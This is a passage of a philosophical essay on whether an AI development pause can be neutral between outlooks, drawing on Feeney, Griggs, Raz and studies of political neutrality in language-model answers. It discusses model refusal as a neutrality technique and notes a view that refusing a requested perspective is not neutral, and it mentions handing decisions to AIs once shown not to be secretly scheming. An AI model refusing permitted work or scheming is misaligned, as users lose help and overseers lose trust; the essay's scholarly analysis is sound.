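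Some people defend neutrality only as protection against bad government. The modern state is so powerful, and the people who run it so fallible, that citizens may not want it to decide what is good for them. Sher (2009), in *Prophylactic neutrality*, accepts that the danger is real but doubts that neutrality is the best protection. He thinks strong legal rights can block the most dangerous abuses while leaving a government free to promote good lives.

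People who expect to lose from a pause may benefit more from enforceable rights than from a promise of neutral intentions. A patient could use a right of appeal to demand an exemption, but she might never discover what the minister intended. Still, rights mainly stop the worst abuses. A government could respect all these rights and still renew a pause every year because it disliked the enthusiasts' movement.

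### When foreseen effects are evidence of a bad aim

Someone who suspects the minister of this will point out that he knew who would lose. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered how much such knowledge proves. Massachusetts ranked veterans who passed its civil-service examinations above non-veterans with higher scores, and more than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, got the second-highest score in an examination in 1971, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans.

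She argued that the preference denied women the equal protection of the laws. Its effect on women was clearly foreseeable, but the Court upheld it by seven votes to two. It held that an unconstitutional purpose requires more than awareness of the consequences. Legislators must have chosen or reaffirmed the policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. The Court accepted that when harm is this inevitable, it is reasonable to infer that legislators wanted it, but it rejected that inference here because the state had a legitimate wish to reward veterans. Justice Stevens added that the preference also disadvantaged about 1.87 million men, compared with 2.95 million women.

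Justice Marshall argued in dissent that when the foreseeable harm is so lopsided, the state should have to prove that sex played no part in its choice. He noted that other governments helped veterans in ways that harmed women less, such as by adding points to veterans' scores. Until 1971, Massachusetts had also exempted jobs "especially calling for women" from the preference, which suggested to him that legislators had considered which jobs women should hold.

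Marshall's point about alternatives is the most useful one for judging a pause. If every effective pause would delay cures, officials who want only safety and officials who also want the enthusiasts to lose would both accept the delay, so accepting it tells us nothing about their motives. But refusing a harmless exemption can tell us a lot. Suppose we start with a 10 per cent suspicion that officials want the enthusiasts to lose. Officials with that aim would refuse a safe medical exemption 80 per cent of the time, and others would refuse it 10 per cent of the time, through haste or excessive caution. After a refusal, the probability that they have the bad aim is

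(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47.

One refusal therefore raises the suspicion from 10 per cent to nearly 50 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why an effect that officials could easily have avoided is better evidence of their aim than a much larger effect that they could not avoid.

Another useful test is whether officials would have adopted the same rule if it had hurt the other side. If a minister would have granted a contemplative order an exemption that she refuses to a club of AI enthusiasts, she can't honestly call the enthusiasts' loss just a side effect.

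### Effects that need a defence even when the aim is innocent

A government can pass this test and still treat people unfairly. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a North Carolina power company that required a high-school diploma and satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. Employees without diplomas whom the company had hired before the requirement were doing the work well.

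The Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covered practices that are fair in form but discriminatory in operation. If a requirement excluded Black applicants and the company couldn't show it was related to the job, the company's good intentions were no defence. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability. An employer can still keep a test with very unequal results if the job really calls for it.

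The Court decided *Feeney* under the Constitution and *Griggs* under a statute, which Congress amended in 1991 to include the disparate-impact rule. The *Feeney* test is whether a government wanted to disadvantage a group, while the *Griggs* test is whether an employer disadvantaged a group without a good enough reason.

The federal government has since turned against the second test. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about discrimination at work, then decided to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. An executive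 order cannot repeal an act of Congress, so these steps left the 1991 provision in force, and workers could still sue their employers themselves.

The order's supporters argue that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to consider race in order to balance their hiring numbers, when they should judge each applicant on merit. A similar worry applies to neutrality between outlooks. A government that had to justify every uneven effect might start counting believers and unbelievers and adjusting its policies to keep their numbers even. But an official can judge whether a burden is necessary without setting quotas, by checking whether a less harmful rule would achieve the same purpose.

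A pause could fail this check even though nobody meant any harm. Suppose officials stop all work on AI systems above a certain size because size is easy to measure. The limit stops work on a large but harmless program that designs antibiotics, and it allows work on a small one that helps people make weapons. The limit passes the *Feeney* test because the officials did not intend to harm patients. It fails a test like the one in *Griggs* if they could have used a measure that tracked danger better at a similar cost.

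### What a government owes the people who lose from a pause

Officials who foresee uneven losses first owe the losers a reason that doesn't depend on contempt for their outlook. Patten argues that the state does an additional, expressive harm when its policy marks some people as less than full members of the community. His example is a state that denies marriage to same-sex couples but allows it to others. A minister who justifies a pause by calling AI enthusiasts a cult insults them on top of whatever they lose. Instead, she could tell them what danger she fears, what evidence would change her mind, and why she rejected milder measures.

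Compensation should depend on how each loss arose. An enthusiast whose movement loses followers during the pause has no claim to compensation if he was free to argue for the movement, just as the cricketers have no claim to a team. A small firm that bought equipment because it relied on an official promise has a better claim. People who bear a large share of the losses and did nothing to create the danger, such as patients, have the best claim.

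Suppose a one-year pause is worth 10 in added safety to each of 900 residents. It costs each of 100 patients 40, net of their own gain in safety, because they must keep paying for an expensive treatment that AI would have replaced. The total gain is 9,000 and the total loss is 4,000. A levy of about 4.44 on each of the 900 would cover the patients' losses and leave each of the 900 about 5.56 better off. If each patient lost 100, the total loss would be 10,000, and the others could not fully compensate them without becoming worse off. The council would then need another reason to go ahead, such as protecting people not yet born, and it should explain that reason to the patients.

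No levy can compensate a patient who dies. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year has a 19 per cent chance of dying during a two-year pause. If she dies, nobody can know whether AI would have saved her, so the government can't identify afterwards which families it owes. It has to help in advance, for example by exempting medical systems that are safe to build and by paying for more research with the tools scientists already have. Helping in advance is also fairer than waiting for claims, because the poorest patients would find it hardest to make them.

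An end date limits how much people can lose under a policy and forces officials to reconsider it. The *Feeney* test covers policies that legislators reaffirm as well as those they adopt. Massachusetts had given veterans some form of preference since 1884, so by the time Feeney sued, its legislators had had decades to see how it affected women. After a year of a pause, officials will likewise know much more about who is losing and which exemptions would have been safe. If they renew it unchanged, they can no longer blame the uneven losses on haste. Automatic renewal lets them avoid that decision, so the people who expect to lose have good reason to insist on a vote.

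## Whether such a policy is more neutral than its alternatives

Legislators who vote on renewing a pause are choosing between the pause and whatever would replace it. If every option has uneven effects, knowing that the pause does too doesn't help them much. They need to know whether it is more neutral than the alternatives. A policy is comparatively neutral if it favours some outlooks over others less than named alternatives do, which is possible even if no policy is absolutely neutral.

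Most philosophers gave up on neutral effects without considering that neutrality might come in degrees. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, explains that they usually rely on one quick argument, that every law has unequal effects. This argument works only against a standard that a law either meets or fails. Tahzib treats neutrality as "gradable" and thinks it involves consequences, justifications and intentions together. He doesn't endorse it as an ideal, since he sides with the perfectionists.

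### Three strengths of the claim

Tahzib treats neutrality as a matter of degree, and Hubinger's spread is a way to measure that degree. The following three claims apply these ideas to a choice between policies, though neither Tahzib nor Hubinger distinguishes them.

- *The narrow claim.* The policy is less uneven than one named rival, measured from one stated baseline.
- *The robust claim.* The policy is less uneven than that rival on every reasonable baseline.
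- *The sweeping claim.* The policy is less uneven than every feasible rival on every reasonable baseline.

The narrow claim is often easy to establish. In the earlier example with four outlooks, holding the status quo had a spread of 10 when measured from the present state, while permanently installing the values of people who favour continuity had a spread of 31.5. We learn little from this comparison if the policy's supporters chose both the rival policy and the baseline.

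The robust claim is more useful because people can accept it without agreeing on a baseline. Holding also beat installing continuity's values when the baseline was no restriction, and when it was a world in which all four outlooks scored the same. But the robust claim fails when the rival is itself a plausible baseline, because the rival then automatically scores zero, which no policy can beat.

A council could avoid this problem by ruling that neither of the two competing policies may serve as the baseline. In the example, holding would then be more neutral than no restriction, whether measured from the present state or from equal scores. But the rule excludes the no-restriction baseline, and a government usually needs to know what would happen without its policy.

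The sweeping claim is probably false. Suppose the town draws lots today between a reservoir, houses and an empty valley, and makes the result permanent. Each of the three groups has a one-in-three chance of getting the use it wants, worth 100 to it, and a two-in-three chance of getting one worth 20. The undecided residents have the same chance of getting the use they would endorse after reflection, so the expected value is 46.7 for all four groups.

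Now suppose the town waits a year for its study. The study is equally likely to lead to each use, and it is certain to find the one that the undecided would endorse. Most people lose 10 from the delay, as before, but the group that wants the valley empty loses nothing.

| Group | Draw lots today | Wait for the study |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the reservoir | 46.7 | 36.7 |
| Wants houses | 46.7 | 36.7 |
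| Wants the valley empty | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Undecided | 46.7 | 90 |

Waiting has the higher average across the groups, at 52.5. But measured from equal scores, waiting has a spread of about 22 and the lottery has a spread of zero. Drawing lots may well be a foolish way to decide about a valley, as supporters of waiting will say. But that objection is about the quality of the decision, and anyone who makes it concedes that the less neutral policy can be the better one.

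### Raz on degrees of neutrality

Raz seems to have taken both sides on whether a state can be more or less neutral. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) quote a book by Raz as saying that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa, discussing the same book, reports him as arguing that we cannot even approximate neutrality between conceptions of the good.

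The two claims are compatible, because the remarks about degree concern what neutrality is, while the denial concerns what a state can do. Uruguay would be closer to neutral if it sent 90 lorries of fuel to one army and 100 to the other than if it sent 10 and 100. That comparison requires only two parties, one kind of help and an agreed starting point. A state that tries to be neutral between conceptions of the good must consider many parties and, on Raz's account, a conflict that involves the whole of life. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reconciles Raz's remarks in a similar way, by limiting the impossibility to neutrality about the ideals that people will adopt in future.

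The argument about baselines is a more serious objection to comparisons. If there are no rational grounds for preferring one baseline, a policy can be nearly neutral from one and far from neutral from another, and nobody can say how close to neutral it is overall. But this objection doesn't defeat the narrow claim, which states its baseline. It doesn't defeat the robust claim either if every reasonable baseline ranks the two policies in the same order, because then there is no need to choose between baselines.

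It is also doubtful that the baseline argument is Raz's own. Iwasa's quotation starts at the verb "claims", and Iwasa supplies Raz as the subject. The subject of the original sentence could be an argument that Raz was examining. The Uruguay passage supports this doubt, because Raz uses the common understanding of neutrality there to argue against the idea that failing to help is a way of hindering. Someone who thought neutrality was an illusion would have little reason to defend its ordinary meaning.

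Iwasa himself treats neutrality as a matter of degree when he says that the state "can approximate neutrality" by supplying an amount that nobody wants. So Raz's remarks support calling one policy more neutral than another in a stated respect, but they give much less support to the hope that a government could move steadily closer to neutrality as such.

### Eight approximations for an AI's answers

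Fisher and colleagues apply Raz's remark to language models. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI can achieve it. Their theoretical reasons are mostly familiar from the debate about states: the ideal favours tolerance and civility, a moderate view is still a view, and doing nothing helps the stronger side. They add that nobody can fully check for neutrality, since consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. Their technical reasons are that people with opinions write and select the training data, and that a model's answers vary, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

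"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four concern single answers, three concern a whole system, and one concerns all the AI systems people use.

| Technique | What it involves | A cost they identify |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | A minority may not learn its rights |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | Stating the current budget share may look like endorsing it |
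| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels its bias | The biased content can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | The model answers alike whoever is asking | It ignores individual needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own bias | It may reinforce that bias |
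| System transparency | The developer documents the model's leanings | Users who know of a bias may still be swayed by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among systems with different biases | Contradictory answers may confuse them |

Fisher and colleagues say that the techniques differ in how close they come to true neutrality, but they don't measure this. Instead, they compare the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency. Some of the techniques also conflict, because a model can't give everyone the same answer and also mirror each user's views.

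They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 3.3 on voting, universal rights, harmful political requests, conspiracy theories and 150 political opinions, each worded in 20 ways to make 3,000 prompts. They chose the response they thought right for each category, and GPT-4o came closest to those choices. It answered 88.6 per cent of the voting questions factually, refused every harmful request, and presented several views on 99.3 per cent of the opinion questions. R1 failed to refuse 83 per cent of the harmful requests and took a side without labelling it on about 21 per cent of the opinion questions.

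These figures measure how closely each model followed the researchers' preferences. The researchers wanted direct answers about the rights in the UN's Universal Declaration, but Claude gave several views 68.8 per cent of the time. Someone who rejects some of those rights might call Claude's answers more neutral. GPT-4o labelled all the responses, including its own, and when two people checked a small sample, the agreement rate was 75 per cent. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the test's method is now more useful than its ranking.

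Researchers disagree about whether refusing to answer is a step towards neutrality. Fisher and colleagues list refusal first among their approximations of neutrality. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes editorial standards, drawn from interviews with senior experts, for a yes-or-no verdict on "approximate neutrality". Under these standards, a model that refuses to write from a perspective the user requested is not neutral. A cautious assistant refuses some requests, so whether it looks neutral may depend on which standard a critic applies.

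### Balanced approval

One way to settle such disagreements is to ask people on each side. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer as one that reaches *maximum equal approval*. They discard any answer if another would get more approval from one side and no less from the other. From the remaining answers, which form the Pareto frontier, they pick the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

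The researchers chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as abortion and gun control, and took 200 questions from Reddit posts. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs. The researchers recruited 7,434 people in the United States. Each person stated a position on four issues, read one answer on each, and rated it without knowing which model had written it.

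Average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, came out as follows for some of the answers.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, conservative answer | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal answer | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer reached maximum equal approval on 60 per cent of the issues, more than any other kind of answer. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The same model wrote the usual and balanced GPT answers, so the instructions probably explain most of the difference between them. The researchers did not ask the other models for balanced answers, and those models might have done as well or better with the same request.

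Grok's usual answers were almost perfectly even, but both sides liked them less than the balanced ones, and they were on the Pareto frontier for only 5 per cent of issues. Discarding inferior answers before comparing gaps stops a model from scoring well by displeasing everyone equally. A council could do the same with policies. It would first reject any policy, such as extinction, that another policy beats for some outlooks without doing worse for the rest, and then compare spreads only among the policies left.

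On average, people's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10 per cent lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side. Some drops were larger, including 26 per cent among conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent among liberals on cutting police budgets. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Such people are like the resident who is certain about the reservoir and sees no point in a study.

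Both projects concern what a model tells people, whereas a status-quo policy determines what people can still do. An answer about the valley can discuss both the reservoir and the houses, but only one of them can be built there. People who approve of a balanced answer might also still object to waiting a year. To find out, a council would have to ask them to rate the delay and its alternatives directly.

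### The three cases against their rivals

Two obvious alternatives to the three status-quo policies are installing one outlook and imposing no restriction. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes a third, which is to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, but only after strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming, have stable preferences, and have decided well when less was at stake.

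If there are moral facts, he hopes these AIs would discover and act on them. If there aren't, he wants them to decide as a parliament would, with each moral theory given seats in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. The parliament would treat the theories that survive reflection fairly evenly. If the AIs instead found a single correct theory and pursued it everywhere, the aim would still be neutral, since nobody would know in advance which theory that would be, but the effects could be as uneven as if someone had installed one outlook on purpose.

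How each case compares with these rivals is a matter of argument, since nobody has measured it.

The cautious assistant has less uneven effects than one that always works for the reservoir, on any baseline that residents are likely to propose. This holds only if the cautious assistant also declines to make the empty valley permanent and if the town eventually decides, because endless deliberation would leave the valley empty for good.

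An unrestricted assistant opens the sluices for whoever has the authority to ask, so it favours residents who hold office or act first. Similarly, Iwasa thinks minimal government favours libertarians. When a few people control the assistant, a cautious one probably treats residents more evenly than an unrestricted one. Caution makes much less difference if all the groups must agree before anyone can give the order.

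A reflective AI conflicts less with a policy of preserving the status quo here than it seems to. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which current human values govern nearby resources, while people use distant parts of space to produce as much value as possible. A town's valley is clearly nearby, so under this compromise the residents would probably still choose what to do with it.

A two-year pause delays most of the people it hinders by two years, whereas a developer who permanently installs one outlook in a dominant AI prevents people with other outlooks from ever prevailing. A patient who dies during the pause is an exception, because she would have done better under an installed outlook that put cures first.

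A pause is not always more even in its effects than no restriction. In the four-outlook example, extinction has a smaller spread from the present state than holding does. So people who expect unrestricted AI to kill everyone, and have the strongest reason to want a pause, can't defend it as the more even policy. Their better argument is that a pause would keep people alive. The narrow claim is more useful to someone who expects unrestricted AI to produce a few big winners and many losers.

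A short pause is compatible with handing decisions to AIs later. Bentham's Bulldog writes mainly about whether to hand over decisions, not when, and he thinks present AIs lack the consistent preferences a handover would require. But he is wary of near-term measures against a handover because they make it less likely ever to happen. If governments kept renewing the pause, he would lose far more than people who want humans to stay in charge. If the handover happened immediately, those people would lose far more than he would, and it would be much harder to undo than a pause.

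The ban on permanent claims is the best candidate for a policy that is robustly more neutral than installing one outlook. One treaty might give a single country the whole solar system, and another might close space forever. A ban that leaves both possibilities open is less extreme than either treaty, whether we measure from the present state or from equal scores.

The ban affects countries more evenly than no restriction would, since it stops those with rockets from making their lead permanent. But it still favours people who want Mars left alone over people who want to settle it. Which policy is more neutral therefore depends partly on whether we compare its effects on different countries or on people with different outlooks.

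The compromise that Bentham's Bulldog suggests might have more equal effects than the ban. People who want familiar human lives near Earth and people who want the galaxies to contain as much value as possible could both get most of what they want, without a long wait. But anyone who wants distant space left untouched would lose permanently. The compromise also requires AIs that nobody has built yet, so it is not a feasible alternative today, though it could become one before a century-long ban ended.

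### Objections to comparing policies

A government can make almost any policy look neutral by comparing it with something terrible. Few people propose imposing one outlook forever, so showing that a pause is more neutral than that does not prove much. Supporters of other policies can also choose weak alternatives for comparison. Bentham's Bulldog argues that handing over decisions needs only to beat the alternative, which he describes as an unguided world where people hardly think about what would be best. He guesses that this world would have less than a tenth of the value of one run on a compromise between reasonable theories. He assumes that humans who stay in control would end up in the unguided world, but a careful period of reflection is meant to prevent that.

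The best way to prevent a government from picking alternatives that make its own policy look better is to let opponents nominate them. Patients, AI enthusiasts and would-be settlers could each name the policy they would prefer, and the government could publish the list before comparing anything. The list would still leave out policies that nobody had thought of.

Another objection is that even the least biased policy may be illegitimate. If a company seized the town's sluices and issued a perfectly even-handed rule for using them, the rule might be fairer than anything the council would adopt, but the company would have no right to impose it. Feltham argues in *Value Engaged* that neutrality cannot guide us by itself, because we need other values to tell us when and how to be neutral. *Lecture I* (2024), on governing an "Algorithmic City", treats proper authority and legitimate procedure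 as separate from neutral justification, and holds that liberals want all three.

This objection is correct. Less uneven effects are a reason to choose one policy over another when somebody has the authority to adopt either, but they don't give anyone that authority. *Lecture I* suggests that limited rules have one advantage, because people are more likely to agree on outer boundaries that rule out the worst conduct than on a ranking of everything permissible. A ban on irreversible steps can be such a boundary, although people who think the status quo is among the worst outcomes will not agree to it.

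A pause can also be more even than its rival from one baseline and less even from another, in which case the measurements don't determine which policy is more neutral overall. Phillips-Brown describes a similar problem with systems that give criminal defendants a single score for their risks of reoffending and fleeing. If one defendant is slightly more likely to reoffend and another is slightly more likely to flee, the aims of reflecting each risk can't determine who should get the higher score.

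In that case the government should make only the narrow claim and report the conflict. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would list an AI system's leanings on several dimensions instead of a single bias score. A government could publish a similar label for a pause, showing what each outlook gains or loses relative to each baseline. Readers could then see who loses under each comparison and argue about which comparison matters.

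### End dates, exemptions and compensation

A government that finds its policy has unequal effects can try to improve it. In the four-outlook example, preserving the status quo gives 10 points each to continuity and the undecided and takes 10 each from reform and expansion, relative to the present state. Changing these figures slightly shows how much the usual remedies help.

Suppose an end date halves the length of the policy. If all gains and losses build up steadily, the spread falls from 10 to 5. But if reformers still lose their full 10 points because their political opportunity passes in the first few months, the spread falls only to about 6.5. End dates can also give some parties a new advantage. A mining company that knows when a ban will lapse can have its rockets ready by then, while a poorer country may need years to catch up.

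Exemptions narrow the spread only if they go to people who lose under the policy. An exemption that restores half of expansion's loss reduces the spread to about 8.9. One that instead gives continuity another 5 points, perhaps because established institutions lobby more effectively, raises the spread to about 11.4. Exemptions may also weaken the policy's protection for everyone, so a government has to check whether the exempt activity is safe.

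In principle, compensation could remove the unevenness entirely if the two outlooks that gain each gave their 10 points to the two that lose. This works only if people accept a substitute for what they lost. Suppose followers of expansion will accept no substitute for a permanent city on Mars. If continuity and the undecided each give 5 points to reform, the spread falls to about 6.1, and all the remaining loss falls on expansion.

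A government could also add remedies to the alternatives. Under no restriction, it could take 20 points from expansion, which gains most, and divide them equally between continuity and the undecided. This would reduce the policy's spread from 24.8 to about 13.9. Holding with no remedy would still have a smaller spread, at 10, but by a much smaller margin. A government that compares a pause with generous compensation to unrestricted AI with none is partly measuring the effect of the compensation.
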